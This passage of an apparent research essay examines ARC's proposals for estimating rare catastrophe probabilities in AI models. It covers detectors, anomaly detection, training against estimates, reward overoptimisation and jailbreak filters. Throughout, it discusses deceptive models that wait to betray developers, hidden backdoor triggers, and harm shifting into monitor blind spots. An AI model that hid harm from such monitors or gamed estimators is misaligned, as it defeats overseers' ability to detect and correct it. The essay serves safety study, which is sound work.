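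Some relevant information is in the world, not in the model M. Matolcsi imagines a model that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Suppose each trait appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the traits are independent, all three appear together in about eight prompts in a trillion. If each trait makes the next 100 times as likely, they appear together in about eight prompts in 100 million, which is 10,000 times as often. A sample of 10,000 prompts would probably not contain even one with two of the traits, so it could not be used to distinguish these cases.

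According to Matolcsi, ARC's position is that an estimator should detect the correlation if M's weights represent it, but otherwise need not. He considers this reasonable, but doubts that the resulting estimates would help developers learn how often ordinary misbehaviour will occur, such as an assistant turning hostile, because a model usually has no information about how often odd prompts will trigger it. A model waiting for an opportunity to misbehave is different, because it has a reason to estimate how often one will come.

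In Winer's view, researchers can learn what users ask from ordinary samples, because nobody has optimised those questions to fool them (unless someone has poisoned the data). But they have to analyse M mechanistically, because training has optimised its parameters to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them.

### Recording facts as the model learns them

ARC's plan to record structure as it forms during training would also record M's knowledge. In Winer's 2026 account, whenever M learns a new fact, researchers would add it to an advice string, the description of M's structure that the estimator uses. If a harmful plan depends on something that M knows and people don't, the estimate should then reflect it.

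The facts can be scientific, such as the refrigerator compound's effect on the ozone layer, or rules of thumb, such as which moves to consider when a Go board looks a certain way. Winer thinks researchers could probably extract all such facts from the training process, though not from the finished model. This would produce an overseer that knows as much as M, which he calls "epistemically competitive".

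*Mechanistic Probability Estimation*, a set of research notes on ARC's agenda, describes the same goal as learning an advice string in parallel with training, using the same compute budget. Without that limit, it would be easy in principle to know whatever the training process "knows", but the result would be useless in practice. Winer gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned board games without any training data. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine the whole network, so in one sense a short program contains all its knowledge of Go, but extracting that knowledge would mean running the training again. He suggests that the advice might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before.

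Better advice does not by itself change what the detector flags. Suppose C is a fixed program that can't detect a danger to the ozone layer. Then the true P(F) for the refrigerator compound is zero, and an estimator given all the chemistry will correctly output zero. For the recorded facts to matter, the definition of a catastrophe must use them too, for example by having the detector forecast the effects of M's output from everything in the advice. Winer's reference to an overseer suggests he has something like this in mind, which would make the recording process part of C.

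People have asked Winer whether this amounts to training a second model that is inherently honest. He calls that "very loosely correct". He adds that developers would still need to train an ordinary network, and that for economic reasons they would probably use the mechanistic model to align that network and then deploy the network.

### Matolcsi's objections

ARC's standard can be read in two ways, and Matolcsi objects to both. The first reading concerns probabilities that training has built into M because they help it perform well. The second concerns what "SGD knows", a phrase ARC researchers sometimes used, where SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm. Matolcsi starts to explain this second idea, then stops and admits that he was only repeating phrases he half remembered.

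The other reading is that researchers should extract the probability that M assigns to its trigger. Matolcsi objects that M could hide this probability like any other belief, which leaves researchers with the original problem of eliciting latent knowledge. He doubts that following a distribution of inputs through the network would help, because the probability appears in the single run in which M makes its plan.

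Matolcsi reports that ARC usually responds that its estimates don't need to be precise in absolute terms and only need to match what the model knows, which might not be hard. This explains why ARC chose the standard, but it doesn't define it. ARC has publicised Matolcsi's posts as examining obstacles it faces. Winer says the posts came out before much of what ARC now considers central to its agenda.

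The recording proposal partly answers Matolcsi. Researchers would collect the underlying facts as M learned them, so they would not need to extract a belief from a finished model that hides it. But a probability that M calculates in deployment, such as the probability that it is now 2032, is not one of those facts, so the estimator would have to derive it from them, probably by reproducing some of M's reasoning. Winer also doesn't claim to know how to turn what M learns into advice, so Matolcsi's complaint that the standard is unclear still applies.

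### Asking why an output looked harmless

ARC plans to use a method it calls mechanistic anomaly detection to tell harmless outputs from ones that M designed to look harmless. The method would use M's knowledge without translating it into human terms.

The Alignment Research Center describes the method in two steps. Researchers first collect cases in which outputs looked good and were good, and find an explanation, π, of how M's computation produced them. They then check whether π also accounts for a new output that looks good. Let f(x) be some measured property of M's output on input x, and let E[f] be its average over the original cases. For a new input x*, researchers ask how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that normally make f vary.

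The diamond in the vault normally looks the same from one frame to the next because a stable arrangement of atoms keeps reflecting light. If a thief swaps it for an atom-for-atom replica, the footage still looks the same, but now because someone copied the diamond. A deceptive model might be detectable through a similar change in what explains its answers. In training, its answers vary with its beliefs about the world because it has decided to be honest for the time being, but when it turns on its developers, its answers vary with its strategy.

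ARC acknowledged that it had no adequate notion of an explanation. Winer writes that the idea sounds sensible in English but that nobody has turned it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture.

Matolcsi's post *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* questions whether there is a workable line between normal and abnormal reasons. Suppose the original cases contain no nanobots, and a robber then attacks the vault with a swarm of them. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots down the robber's, and the diamond falls back into place. The diamond is still in the vault, but not for the usual reason. ARC accepts that such events would cause false alarms. Matolcsi fears that even a new type of drilling machine would cause one, while others at ARC expect them only from more outlandish events. An engineering assistant is supposed to produce new designs, so it would presumably cause many false alarms.

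A deceptive model could cause the opposite error. Matolcsi points out that such a model always does whatever best helps it gain power in the long run. It behaves well in training and later betrays its developers for this same reason, so a broad definition of "the usual reason" would include the betrayal.

ARC has proposed a way to tell tampering from harmless novelty. Tampering is fragile, because an AI that tampers with only half the cameras leaves them showing inconsistent pictures. If researchers remove part of an honest plan, the diamond may disappear, but the cameras will still agree. Researchers could therefore use the predictor to work out what the cameras would show after various incomplete versions of a plan, and reject the plan if the cameras disagree in any of them.

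Matolcsi likes the idea but doubts that it works when the AI tampers indirectly, by hiring people or building another AI to do it. Half of a hiring plan probably leads to no tampering, so the camera pictures are consistent. The test can also reject an honest plan. If a robber is attacking the cameras and the AI defends all of them, removing half its actions leaves some cameras unprotected, and the pictures conflict. ARC acknowledges the second weakness but has no solution.

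### Experiments with "quirky" models

Researchers have tested simpler versions of these ideas on models deliberately trained to give wrong answers. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, created 12 datasets and fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained linear probes, which calculate a weighted sum of a model's activations, to recover the correct answer. The probes, especially those on the middle layers, usually recovered it even when the model's output was wrong.

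This is good evidence that a network can represent a correct answer that its output contradicts. But the researchers knew the answers, and the models had learned a fixed quirk, not a plan to deceive. For a catastrophic plan that people can't assess, developers would lack the labels to check whether a probe was reading M's belief or predicting human judgment.

Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether detectors could flag unusual behaviour without knowing the quirk in advance. They trained the detectors on one environment and had them flag any examples from a test environment that differed substantially from the training data. They tried many internal features and many rules for scoring how unusual an example was. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous examples very well on some tasks, but none worked well across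 all models and tasks.

Johnston and colleagues motivate their work with models that respond to cues their supervisors don't notice. For example, a model may learn to flatter because flattery affects how supervisors rate it, even if they don't realise this. Johnston and colleagues suggest that anomaly detection may be effective where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses probably require advances in both detection and evaluation. A developer can't tell in advance whether a detector will work on a new model, so its success on some tasks gives little assurance that it would detect a catastrophe that has never occurred.

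The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has proposed a more demanding test. Defenders would commit to a detection method before an attacker decides how to hide a backdoor (a secret trigger for bad behaviour) in a model, and would then have to recognise inputs that activate it. ARC also suggested cases without an artificial trigger. For instance, when a character in a story gives a wrong answer, the detector would have to tell whether the model doesn't know the right answer or thinks that the character doesn't. This is closer to the distinction that a catastrophe detector needs to make, because the outputs look alike and only the reasons for them differ.

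## Training a model to lower its estimated catastrophe probability

Developers who can estimate P(F) can also try to lower it. In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center describes a scheme with two sides. The developers adjust the input distribution D to make P(F) as high as possible, and at the same time train M to make it as low as possible. In effect, they are looking for

min over M, max over D, of P(C(M(x)) = 1) with x drawn from D

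D serves as the red team. If the developers could find a catastrophic input, they would maximize P(F) by putting all of D's probability on it, and the scheme would amount to ordinary adversarial training. If they can't, they might still find a family of inputs, such as news articles with blanks for unknown details, on which the estimate rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion. They can then train M to lower the estimate, even though no one has seen M misbehave.

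The 2024 essay from the Alignment Research Center contains an early version of this scheme in which D is Gaussian. The developers choose the means and covariances that give the highest estimated probability, then train M to lower it. When a forum reader asked where the starting distribution would come from in the version with independent features, the Alignment Research Center suggested choosing the one with the highest estimate, but added that this probably wouldn't work that well in practice. Matolcsi also doubts that developers can find a suitable D. He thinks it is hard to describe a complicated distribution in which every sample is a realistic input, and even harder to predict that M might misbehave on that distribution when nobody can name an input on which it would.

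The developers also have to train M to be useful, because a model that refuses every request has a P(F) of zero.

### A training signal without a bad example

Wu and Hilton argue that training M to lower the estimate generalises adversarial training. If the estimate is a differentiable function of M's weights, developers can lower it by gradient descent, which adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the estimate.

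With importance sampling, only inputs that cause the bad output add to the estimate, so developers can train only on the failures they have found, as in adversarial training.

Activation extrapolation can give an estimate above zero even if every sampled output was fine. Suppose the bad output is a single token, and on ordinary inputs its score is on average five standard deviations below the highest score. A Gaussian fit gives the token a probability of about 3 in 10 million. If the developers train M until the average gap is six standard deviations, the estimate drops almost 300-fold, to about one in a billion, even if the token never appears in a sample.

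Such training can miss a rare trigger. In the same example, suppose that on one input in a billion, a hidden trigger puts the bad token ten standard deviations ahead. An event this rare adds only about two ten-millionths to the variance of the scores, so the fitted Gaussian hardly changes. The developers could train M until the estimate was near one in a trillion, and the true probability would still be one in a billion.

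Matolcsi writes that developers could treat the estimate as a real probability of catastrophe, or simply as a number to make smaller. The second use is less demanding, because an estimate that is always ten times too high still shows which way to change the weights. He considers this second use promising, even with much simpler tools than the ones ARC has in mind, but says that a solution for the worst case would eventually need meaningful probabilities.

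### Three ways the estimate can fall

Apart from a drop in false alarms, training can lower the estimate of P(F) in three ways:

1. M does less harm, so both P(F) and P(H) fall.
2. M's harm moves into the detector's blind spots. P(F) falls, but P(H) may not.
3. M changes in a way that makes the estimator wrong. The estimate falls, but P(F) may not.

Gradient descent can lower the estimated catastrophe probability, P(F), by making the model M cause fewer catastrophes or by making the detector miss more of them, and it does not distinguish between the two. For example, if a dangerous shortcut makes M's plans more useful, changing the shortcut so that the detector misses it lowers P(F) and keeps the plans useful.

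The third way is for M to learn redundant checks, which does not require it to deceive anyone. Suppose M misbehaves whenever a condition holds, and the condition holds for one input in 1,000. During training, M learns to check the condition in three separate places and to misbehave only if all three checks succeed. The checks always succeed together, so M behaves exactly as before. But an estimator that treats them as independent now gives a probability of one in a billion instead of one in 1,000. Training against such an estimator would favour redundant checks.

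A second invented example distinguishes reducing harm from hiding it. Suppose M has a 10⁻⁴ probability of producing harm of a kind the detector can recognise, and the detector catches 99% of that harm. M also has a 10⁻⁶ probability of producing harm the detector can't recognise. Training then cuts the probability of recognisable harm a thousandfold, but 5% of the original probability moves to harm the detector can't recognise.

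| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Recognisable harm | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Unrecognisable harm | 10⁻⁶ | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| True catastrophe probability, P(H) | 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Flagged probability, P(F) | 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Recall | 98% | 1.6% |

Training lowers P(F) a thousandfold but P(H) only about 17-fold. M is much safer, but P(F) is now about 60 times too low, whereas before training it was within 2% of P(H). Correcting for recall wouldn't help if the developers used the 98% recall they had measured before training.

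P(F) also doesn't show how much harm has moved. It would have fallen exactly a thousandfold whether none of the harm had moved or half of it had. P(H) would have fallen 92-fold if none had moved, but only twofold if half had.

Further training against the same detector would barely lower P(H). Another thousandfold cut in P(F) would reduce it only from 6.1 to 6.0 in a million, even if the detector missed no more harm than it does now.

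### What has to be robust

The reader who questioned the Alignment Research Center (ARC) about robustness compared its proposal with the simpler idea of training M against a monitor. The reader wrote that if the monitor was not robust enough for that to work, training against the estimate would fail for the same reason. ARC agreed, using a one-in-a-million chance of detection as its standard for a robust detector.

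In the example, the detector would in that case catch one in a million of the harms in the second row. After training, these harms would add 6 × 10⁻¹² to P(F), while the recognisable harm would still add about 10⁻⁷. The developers would have to cut the recognisable harm by another factor of about 16,000 to make the two contributions equal. Training would put much pressure on the hidden harm only after that, and only if the estimator was accurate for probabilities of around one in a trillion.

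The detector's one-in-a-million chance of catching a harmful plan would also have to hold throughout training. If M changed its harmful plans so that this chance fell to one in a billion, their contribution to P(F) would fall a thousandfold, exactly as if M had made the plans a thousand times less often. ARC's condition therefore has to hold for every plan that training could lead M to produce, including plans it would never have produced beforehand. If it does, P(H) is still at most a million times P(F), however long the training lasts.

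The estimator has a similar problem. ARC admitted that it is hard to know whether its best guesses are reasonable, "especially when you train against them". Matolcsi worries that training against the estimate will lead to dangerous "Goodharting" unless the estimate is a very reliable indication of the catastrophe probability. The term comes from Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

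In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from the Alignment Research Center, Winer calls for an "adversarially robust estimator". Developers would train M until this estimator gave an acceptably small probability of catastrophe. He hopes to make it robust by recording what M learns during training. That would address the third way the estimate can fall, because an estimator with a record of the redundant checks would treat them as one, but it would not address blind spots in a fixed detector. In the table, a perfectly robust estimator would correctly report a P(F) of 9.9 × 10⁻⁸, but P(H) is about 60 times higher.

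To address C's blind spots, ARC plans to add an anomaly detector, A, which outputs 1 when C outputs 0 for an unusual reason. The developers would train M to minimise the probability that either C or A outputs 1, and would choose D to maximise it. If A had caught nine-tenths of the harm that moved into C's blind spots in the example, the combined probability would have fallen only about 22-fold, close to the true 17-fold, and the developers could have kept training on what remained. But they would be training M against A too, so A's blind spots would matter in the same way. ARC has not yet worked out how to build A.

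### Over-optimised reward models

Researchers have measured a similar problem in chatbot training. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is an imperfect measure of human judgment, much as the catastrophe detector is an imperfect measure of real harm.

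Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when this training goes too far. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as the true one. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller reward models, the proxies. They then optimised a language model against a proxy, using either reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's weights, or best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

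The proxy score kept rising, while the true score rose, peaked and then fell. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the original. For best-of-n sampling, the true score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on such things as the size of the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the whole gain is lost. Gao and his co-authors chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

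If the proxy's only fault had been independent, normally distributed noise, the true score would always have risen with the proxy score, though more slowly. The true score fell, so either the noise must have been of a more extreme kind or the errors must have been systematic. Catastrophe detectors can likewise miss catastrophes at random or because of blind spots.

Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest true scores at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and true scores was almost the same for both, so the larger model did not exploit the proxy more. This is mildly reassuring for developers who use a weak detector, but both models were small by current standards, and neither was trying to deceive the proxy.

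The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the language model directly on pairs of answers, using GPT-4's judgments as the true score. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results well. Correcting for answer length, which models can exploit, did not reduce the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

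Recent experiments show how much the outcome depends on the proxy. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal-reasoning model with a proxy that rewarded surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed close to zero. Because the true reward did not improve early on, stopping sooner would not have helped.

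A proxy can also be wrong without causing any harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant ranks every answer correctly, so optimising it can't systematically lower the true reward. A detector that misses half of all catastrophes purely at random is a similar case. If training couldn't change its recall, a thousandfold fall in P(F) would mean a thousandfold fall in P(H). Errors matter when they are related to the behaviour that training favours. The same paper describes a prompt change that raised the measured match between a model's explanations and the expected ones from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model was copying the vocabulary of the expected explanations, and its precision at identifying defects did not improve.

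*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) proposes a general hypothesis that heavy optimisation pushes a model towards changes in behaviour that the evaluator can't detect, which it calls the evaluator's "null space". This hypothesis describes what happens to the hidden 5% in the example. In some experiments, models trained against a monitor kept misbehaving in ways that the monitor no longer caught.

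Unlike a reward model, which scores every answer, a catastrophe detector should rarely flag anything, so training against it would usually have a much weaker signal. Researchers in the reward experiments also located the peak by checking against a true score, which developers don't have for catastrophes.

### Keeping a detector out of training

Developers could train M against one detector and then measure it with a second detector not used in training. Suppose the second detector, like the first, catches 99% of the recognisable harm in the example, but also catches half of the harm that the first can't recognise. The first detector's flagged probability falls a thousandfold, while the second's falls only about 32-fold, from 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻⁶. This disagreement would be a warning that harm had moved to forms the first detector can't recognise. If the second detector missed the same harm as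 the first, both probabilities would fall a thousandfold and there would be no warning. Current judges do tend to share mistakes.

The second detector loses its independence if developers act on its results too often. Training many versions of M and releasing the one it flags least optimises against it by selection. Gao and colleagues found that selection alone was enough to cause over-optimisation. In their setting, picking the best of ten answers gives a divergence from the original model of about 1.4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), compared with 5.9 for the best of 1,000. By analogy, developers could probably consult a held-out detector a few times without making it much less independent, but not after every training step.

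They would need to check the estimator separately, because redundant checks in M could make the estimates wrong for both detectors. For events common enough to count, they could compare the estimates with those from plain sampling before and after training. A large drop in the estimator's accuracy would show that M had changed in the third way, though only for those events.

### Updating the detector and the estimator

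Developers could also retrain the detector on M's new outputs after each round of training, but they would need reviewers who could recognise the harm the detector had missed. In the example, that harm occurs about six times in a million outputs, so reviewers would have to read about 170,000 outputs on average to find one case. This is expensive but possible, though it would not be if the harm occurred once in a billion outputs.

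Winer proposes updating the estimator as M learns, which doesn't need labels. The Alignment Research Center accepts that finding the description of M's structure might take as much computation as training M. That would double the total computation, which the center calls "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe".

ARC's conjecture about such estimators doesn't quite cover this use. In the version that includes training, the estimator comes first, then any training algorithm, then a matching algorithm that explains the result. But if developers train M to lower the estimate, the training and the explanation depend on each other. They could avoid this by producing a new explanation of the whole process, including the training against the old estimate. If the conjecture is true, the new estimate should be accurate on average, but training M against it would raise the same problem.

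### Limiting the optimisation

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. In the example, suppose that 5% of the recognisable harm that disappears is hidden rather than prevented. If P(F) falls tenfold, P(H) falls 6.5-fold. If P(F) falls a hundredfold, P(H) falls 14.5-fold, and if P(F) falls a millionfold, P(H) still falls only about 17-fold. Nearly all the benefit comes from the first hundredfold reduction in P(F), and after that the gap between P(F) and P(H) keeps growing.

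Developers usually limit optimisation by restricting how far the trained model may diverge from the original. Gao and colleagues found that adding a penalty for divergence had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the true score at a given divergence, though they warned that this could depend on their settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer a rule for where to stop. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The gain in true score grew roughly as

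√min(log N, K)

where N is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed divergence. Developers should therefore let K grow in line with log N, because a smaller K wastes some of the data and a larger one risks over-optimisation. More data helps only slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log N and raises the achievable gain by about 41%.

A divergence limit of this kind would do little to control rare behaviour. In the worked example, training changes what M does on only about one output in 10,000. If the relative frequencies of M's other outputs stay the same, the divergence is about 0.0001 nats, far below the several nats in the reward experiments. Training could therefore move M's harm into a blind spot without coming near the limit. Gao and colleagues point out more generally that a very small but well-targeted change could substantially alter a model's behaviour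 within a small divergence budget.

Developers could instead limit how far they lower P(F), for example by stopping after a hundredfold reduction. That would keep P(F) closer to P(H), but a model that started with a P(H) of one in 10,000 would still have a P(H) far above one in a billion.

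## Whether a reliable detector makes the estimate unnecessary

Developers could also use a catastrophe detector directly, by running it on every output in deployment and blocking whatever it flags. This practice, runtime filtering, is the basis of a dilemma for low probability estimation:

1. The detector C is either reliable or unreliable.
2. If C is unreliable, an estimate of P(F) is a misleading guide to P(H).
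3. If C is reliable, developers can run it on every output and block what it flags.
4. Doing so prevents the catastrophes, whatever P(F) is.
5. The estimate is therefore either misleading or unnecessary.

In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), Matolcsi accepts much of this. He writes that assuming a reliable detector as fast as M would "assume away the whole problem", because developers could use it as a filter. ARC therefore often assumed a detector that was reliable but far too slow to run on every output.

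Matolcsi thinks such a detector is not entirely implausible, because a weaker, trusted model that reasons at great length might match a stronger model that answers quickly. But it is unclear how much ability a model gains from extra time, and a trusted model that debates copies of itself for a very long time might not stay trustworthy. He remembers only a vague proposal for checking whether it would. ARC mostly treated the slow detector as an intermediate step and hoped to do without it later.

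The second premise treats all unreliable detectors alike, but one that misses catastrophes at random can still support a useful estimate. The third and fourth premises depend on what C costs to run and on what happens when it blocks an output.

### The cost of checking every output

In its 2024 essay, the Alignment Research Center assumes that developers can run C during training but that filtering all of M's outputs would be "prohibitively expensive". If one run of C takes as much compute as 20 runs of M, for example, each filtered output takes as much compute as 21 unfiltered ones.

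An estimate takes a fixed amount of compute, E, however many outputs M later produces, while filtering runs C on every output. The estimate therefore takes less compute than filtering once the number of outputs exceeds E divided by the compute for one run of C. If one run of C takes as much compute as 20 runs of M, and the estimate takes as much as 20 million runs of M, the threshold is a million outputs.

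E could be much larger, since ARC accepts that an estimator might need as much computation as training M. Suppose, as an invented example, that training uses as much computation as 10 billion runs of M. Running C on every output would then use as much computation as the estimate after 500 million outputs, or half a day for a model that produces a billion outputs a day. But if a run of C used only a hundredth as much computation as a run of M, matching the estimate would take a trillion outputs, or nearly three years, and developers would probably have replaced M by then.

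Developers would also need a new estimate for each new version of M. An estimate doesn't block anything, so developers who get a high one have paid E and still need a filter or a safer model. The estimate saves money only if it is low enough to justify running M unfiltered.

Developers can't save computation by testing a sample of outputs before deployment instead of filtering every output with C. Suppose they want 95% confidence that C would flag less than one output, on average, over the whole deployment. By the rule of three, they would need about three times as many test runs as there will be outputs in deployment, so filtering every output would take less computation. An estimate could save computation only if the method needed much less of it than sampling does. Outperforming random sampling has been the Alignment Research Center's goal since 2025.

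A first check that uses little compute can also reduce the total, if it sends only suspicious outputs to C. Suppose the check uses almost no compute and sends on 5.5% of outputs, and C uses as much compute as 20 runs of M. C then adds only 1.1 runs per output on average, so serving M takes about twice the compute of running M alone, instead of 21 times. But C can't catch a plan that it never receives, so the combined recall cannot exceed that of the first check.

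A reader of ARC's essay thought that having a weaker trusted model check M's outputs would solve most of the problems that estimation is meant to address. This check would take little compute if the weaker model answered in a single pass. For example, a model a tenth of M's size would probably add no more than a tenth to the compute needed to run M.

This is a problem for ARC, because the argument that estimation saves compute applies only if the detector is slow, while ARC's estimation methods so far work only with simple detectors. Unless those methods can be extended to detectors that reason at length, the case for estimation has to rest on something other than saving compute.

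### When blocking an output is dangerous

If a filter blocks an engineering assistant's answer, the engineer can usually wait or ask a colleague. But the Alignment Research Center notes that filtering might itself be catastrophic in a high-stakes situation with no safe fallback action. Suppose M operates the gates of a dam during a flood. If C wrongly blocks an instruction to open a gate and nobody is ready to take over, the dam may fail.

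Let d be the probability that blocking an output leads to a disaster as bad as those the filter is meant to prevent. Per output, the filter prevents about r·h catastrophes and causes about f·d, so it does more harm than good if

d > r·h / f

Suppose M's catastrophe rate h is one in a million, and the filter has 90% recall and wrongly blocks one harmless output in 2,000. The limit on d is then about one in 560, and it falls to about one in 560,000 if h is one in a billion. The rarer the catastrophes, the safer the fallback has to be for filtering to be worthwhile.

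In such cases, an estimate made beforehand could help developers decide whether to put M in charge. This is a good reason to want an estimate, but it applies less often than it may seem to, since many settings lack a safe fallback only because nobody has provided one. Keeping a trained operator on duty at the dam may be much easier than estimating a probability of one in a billion. Where no fallback is possible, a deceptive model would have a reason to wait for that situation before acting, because developers could not safely block it.

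### Assurance before release

ARC's main reply to the reader was that checking outputs doesn't give developers a model they believe is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A filter can't show that M would attempt a catastrophe until M attempts one. Developers can then train M not to do it again, but by that point M is already in use. The reader agreed that suppressing catastrophic behavior before deployment would be valuable if developers lacked the time or resources to retrain M during deployment.

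The estimate is less informative about the remaining risk if developers also use C as a filter. The filter blocks everything C flags, so the remaining risk comes entirely from what C misses. If C misses catastrophes at random and has no false alarms, that risk is

P(F) × (1 − r) / r

If P(F) is one in a million and C has 90% recall, the probability of a catastrophe that C misses is about one in 9 million. Any catastrophes M causes in C's blind spots, which the recall figure doesn't cover, add to this.

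A P(F) far above the rate for a harmless model could still be a sign that M has harmful aims. Developers shouldn't release M in that case, even behind a filter that blocks everything C flags, because M might also cause catastrophes that C misses.

A filter also protects people only where someone runs it. If developers publish M's weights, or someone steals them, others can run M without C. A low estimate would still be evidence about M if the new users' inputs resembled D.

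### Filters now in use

Anthropic has published figures for two generations of filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first. Its developers wrote a "constitution", a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content, which allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. They used Claude to generate training examples from this list, then trained one filter to check users' requests and another to check the model's answers.

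In a test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% against Claude with the filters. The filters stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. They increased computing costs by 23.7%. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system, and 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it over a week. Four of them got answers to all eight forbidden questions, and one of the four used a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works across the questions.

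*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which judges requests and answers together. The older filters judged them separately, so an answer could look harmless out of context. ARC allows for the same change when it passes x to C along with M(x).

The new system uses a linear probe on the model's activations to check every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a separate language model. It then combines the two scores. The probe needs little computation because it reuses activations the model has already computed. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters.

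One study compared four designs by paying people to attack them. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight target questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Computing cost relative to the earlier design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers (earlier design) | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
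| One filter for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both language models | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then language model (final system) | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. This is consistent with 3.5% of the original 23.7%, which is about 0.8%. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of conversations to the second stage.

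The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But Cunningham and colleagues' version of the earlier design refused only 0.073% of traffic, which makes the fall about 32%. Both intermediate systems also refused less traffic than the final one.

Attackers found only one vulnerability in the final system, but this is also weak evidence that it is harder to break than the earlier design. At the earlier design's rate, they would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. The target questions and rewards also changed between rounds. Expert attackers outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the design with two language models, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

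The vulnerability rates are not miss rates, because they depend on the attackers' skill and persistence and exclude attacks that get only one dangerous answer. In a test that comes closer to measuring misses, a probe reading all the model's layers let about 1.4% of about 7,000 recorded attacks succeed when its threshold was set to refuse 0.1% of a public set of conversations. Cunningham and colleagues note that this kind of test may underestimate how many attacks would succeed.

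Like a catastrophe detector, these filters are programs that label outputs as harmful or harmless. They show that filtering can take little compute when experts can recognise the harm in the text. A detector for the engineering assistant would have to forecast the consequences of new designs, which is harder.

Anthropic's filters also defend against users who try to misuse a model, whereas ARC's detector has to work when M itself is trying to deceive it. Anthropic argues that an attacker can manipulate a model's output much more easily than its internal activations. That is plausible for a user who controls only the prompt, but a probe might still fail on a model with harmful aims of its own.

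Anthropic also says it could respond to misuse by investigating users who repeatedly trigger the filters and updating the filters when it finds a weakness. Developers can't rely on updates after a failure if even one failure is unacceptable.

Detectors, like filters, may benefit from combining a probe with a language model. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores were less correlated with those of a separate language model than two language models' scores were with each other, and that combining the probe with a language model worked better than combining two language models. They chose the weights for each combination on the test data, which may have inflated the results somewhat. Still, judges that all read text tend to share mistakes, and a detector that reads activations may have different blind spots.

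### What each use demands of the detector

Filtering requires high recall on every kind of catastrophic output. Suppose M produces a billion outputs, of which 1,000 are catastrophic. A filter with 95% recall would let 50 of those through. To reduce the expected number that get through to 0.01, the filter could miss no more than one in 100,000 catastrophic outputs.

A detector needs far lower recall for estimation than for filtering. Even a one-in-a-million chance of catching each kind of catastrophe might be enough to expose a deceptive model, but a filter with that recall would let almost every catastrophe through.

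A detector used as a filter can have more false alarms than one used for an estimate. Users can put up with a system that refuses one request in 2,000. But if most of those refusals are false alarms, which seems likely for ordinary traffic, P(F) would be about one in 2,000 for any model, however safe. To detect a signal of one in a billion, an estimate might need a false-alarm rate of one in 100 billion, so this filter's rate would be about 50 million times too high.

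A filter can use any method that answers in time, including searching the web or asking a person, but a mechanistic estimate needs a detector that researchers can write down as a fixed function and analyse. An ARC researcher who replied to Matolcsi had looked for an application that would not require explaining facts about the outside world, and the only candidate was low probability estimation with a formally defined catastrophe and input distribution. The researcher and colleagues did not find it especially compelling, partly because requiring formal events and distributions limits its value.

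"Reliable" therefore has two senses in the dilemma. A detector can be reliable enough to support an estimate but not to use as a filter, or the reverse. The table shows where estimation still has a role, assuming that C has extremely few false alarms and that an estimator can analyse it.

| Cost of running C | Recall | Safe fallback | Role for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
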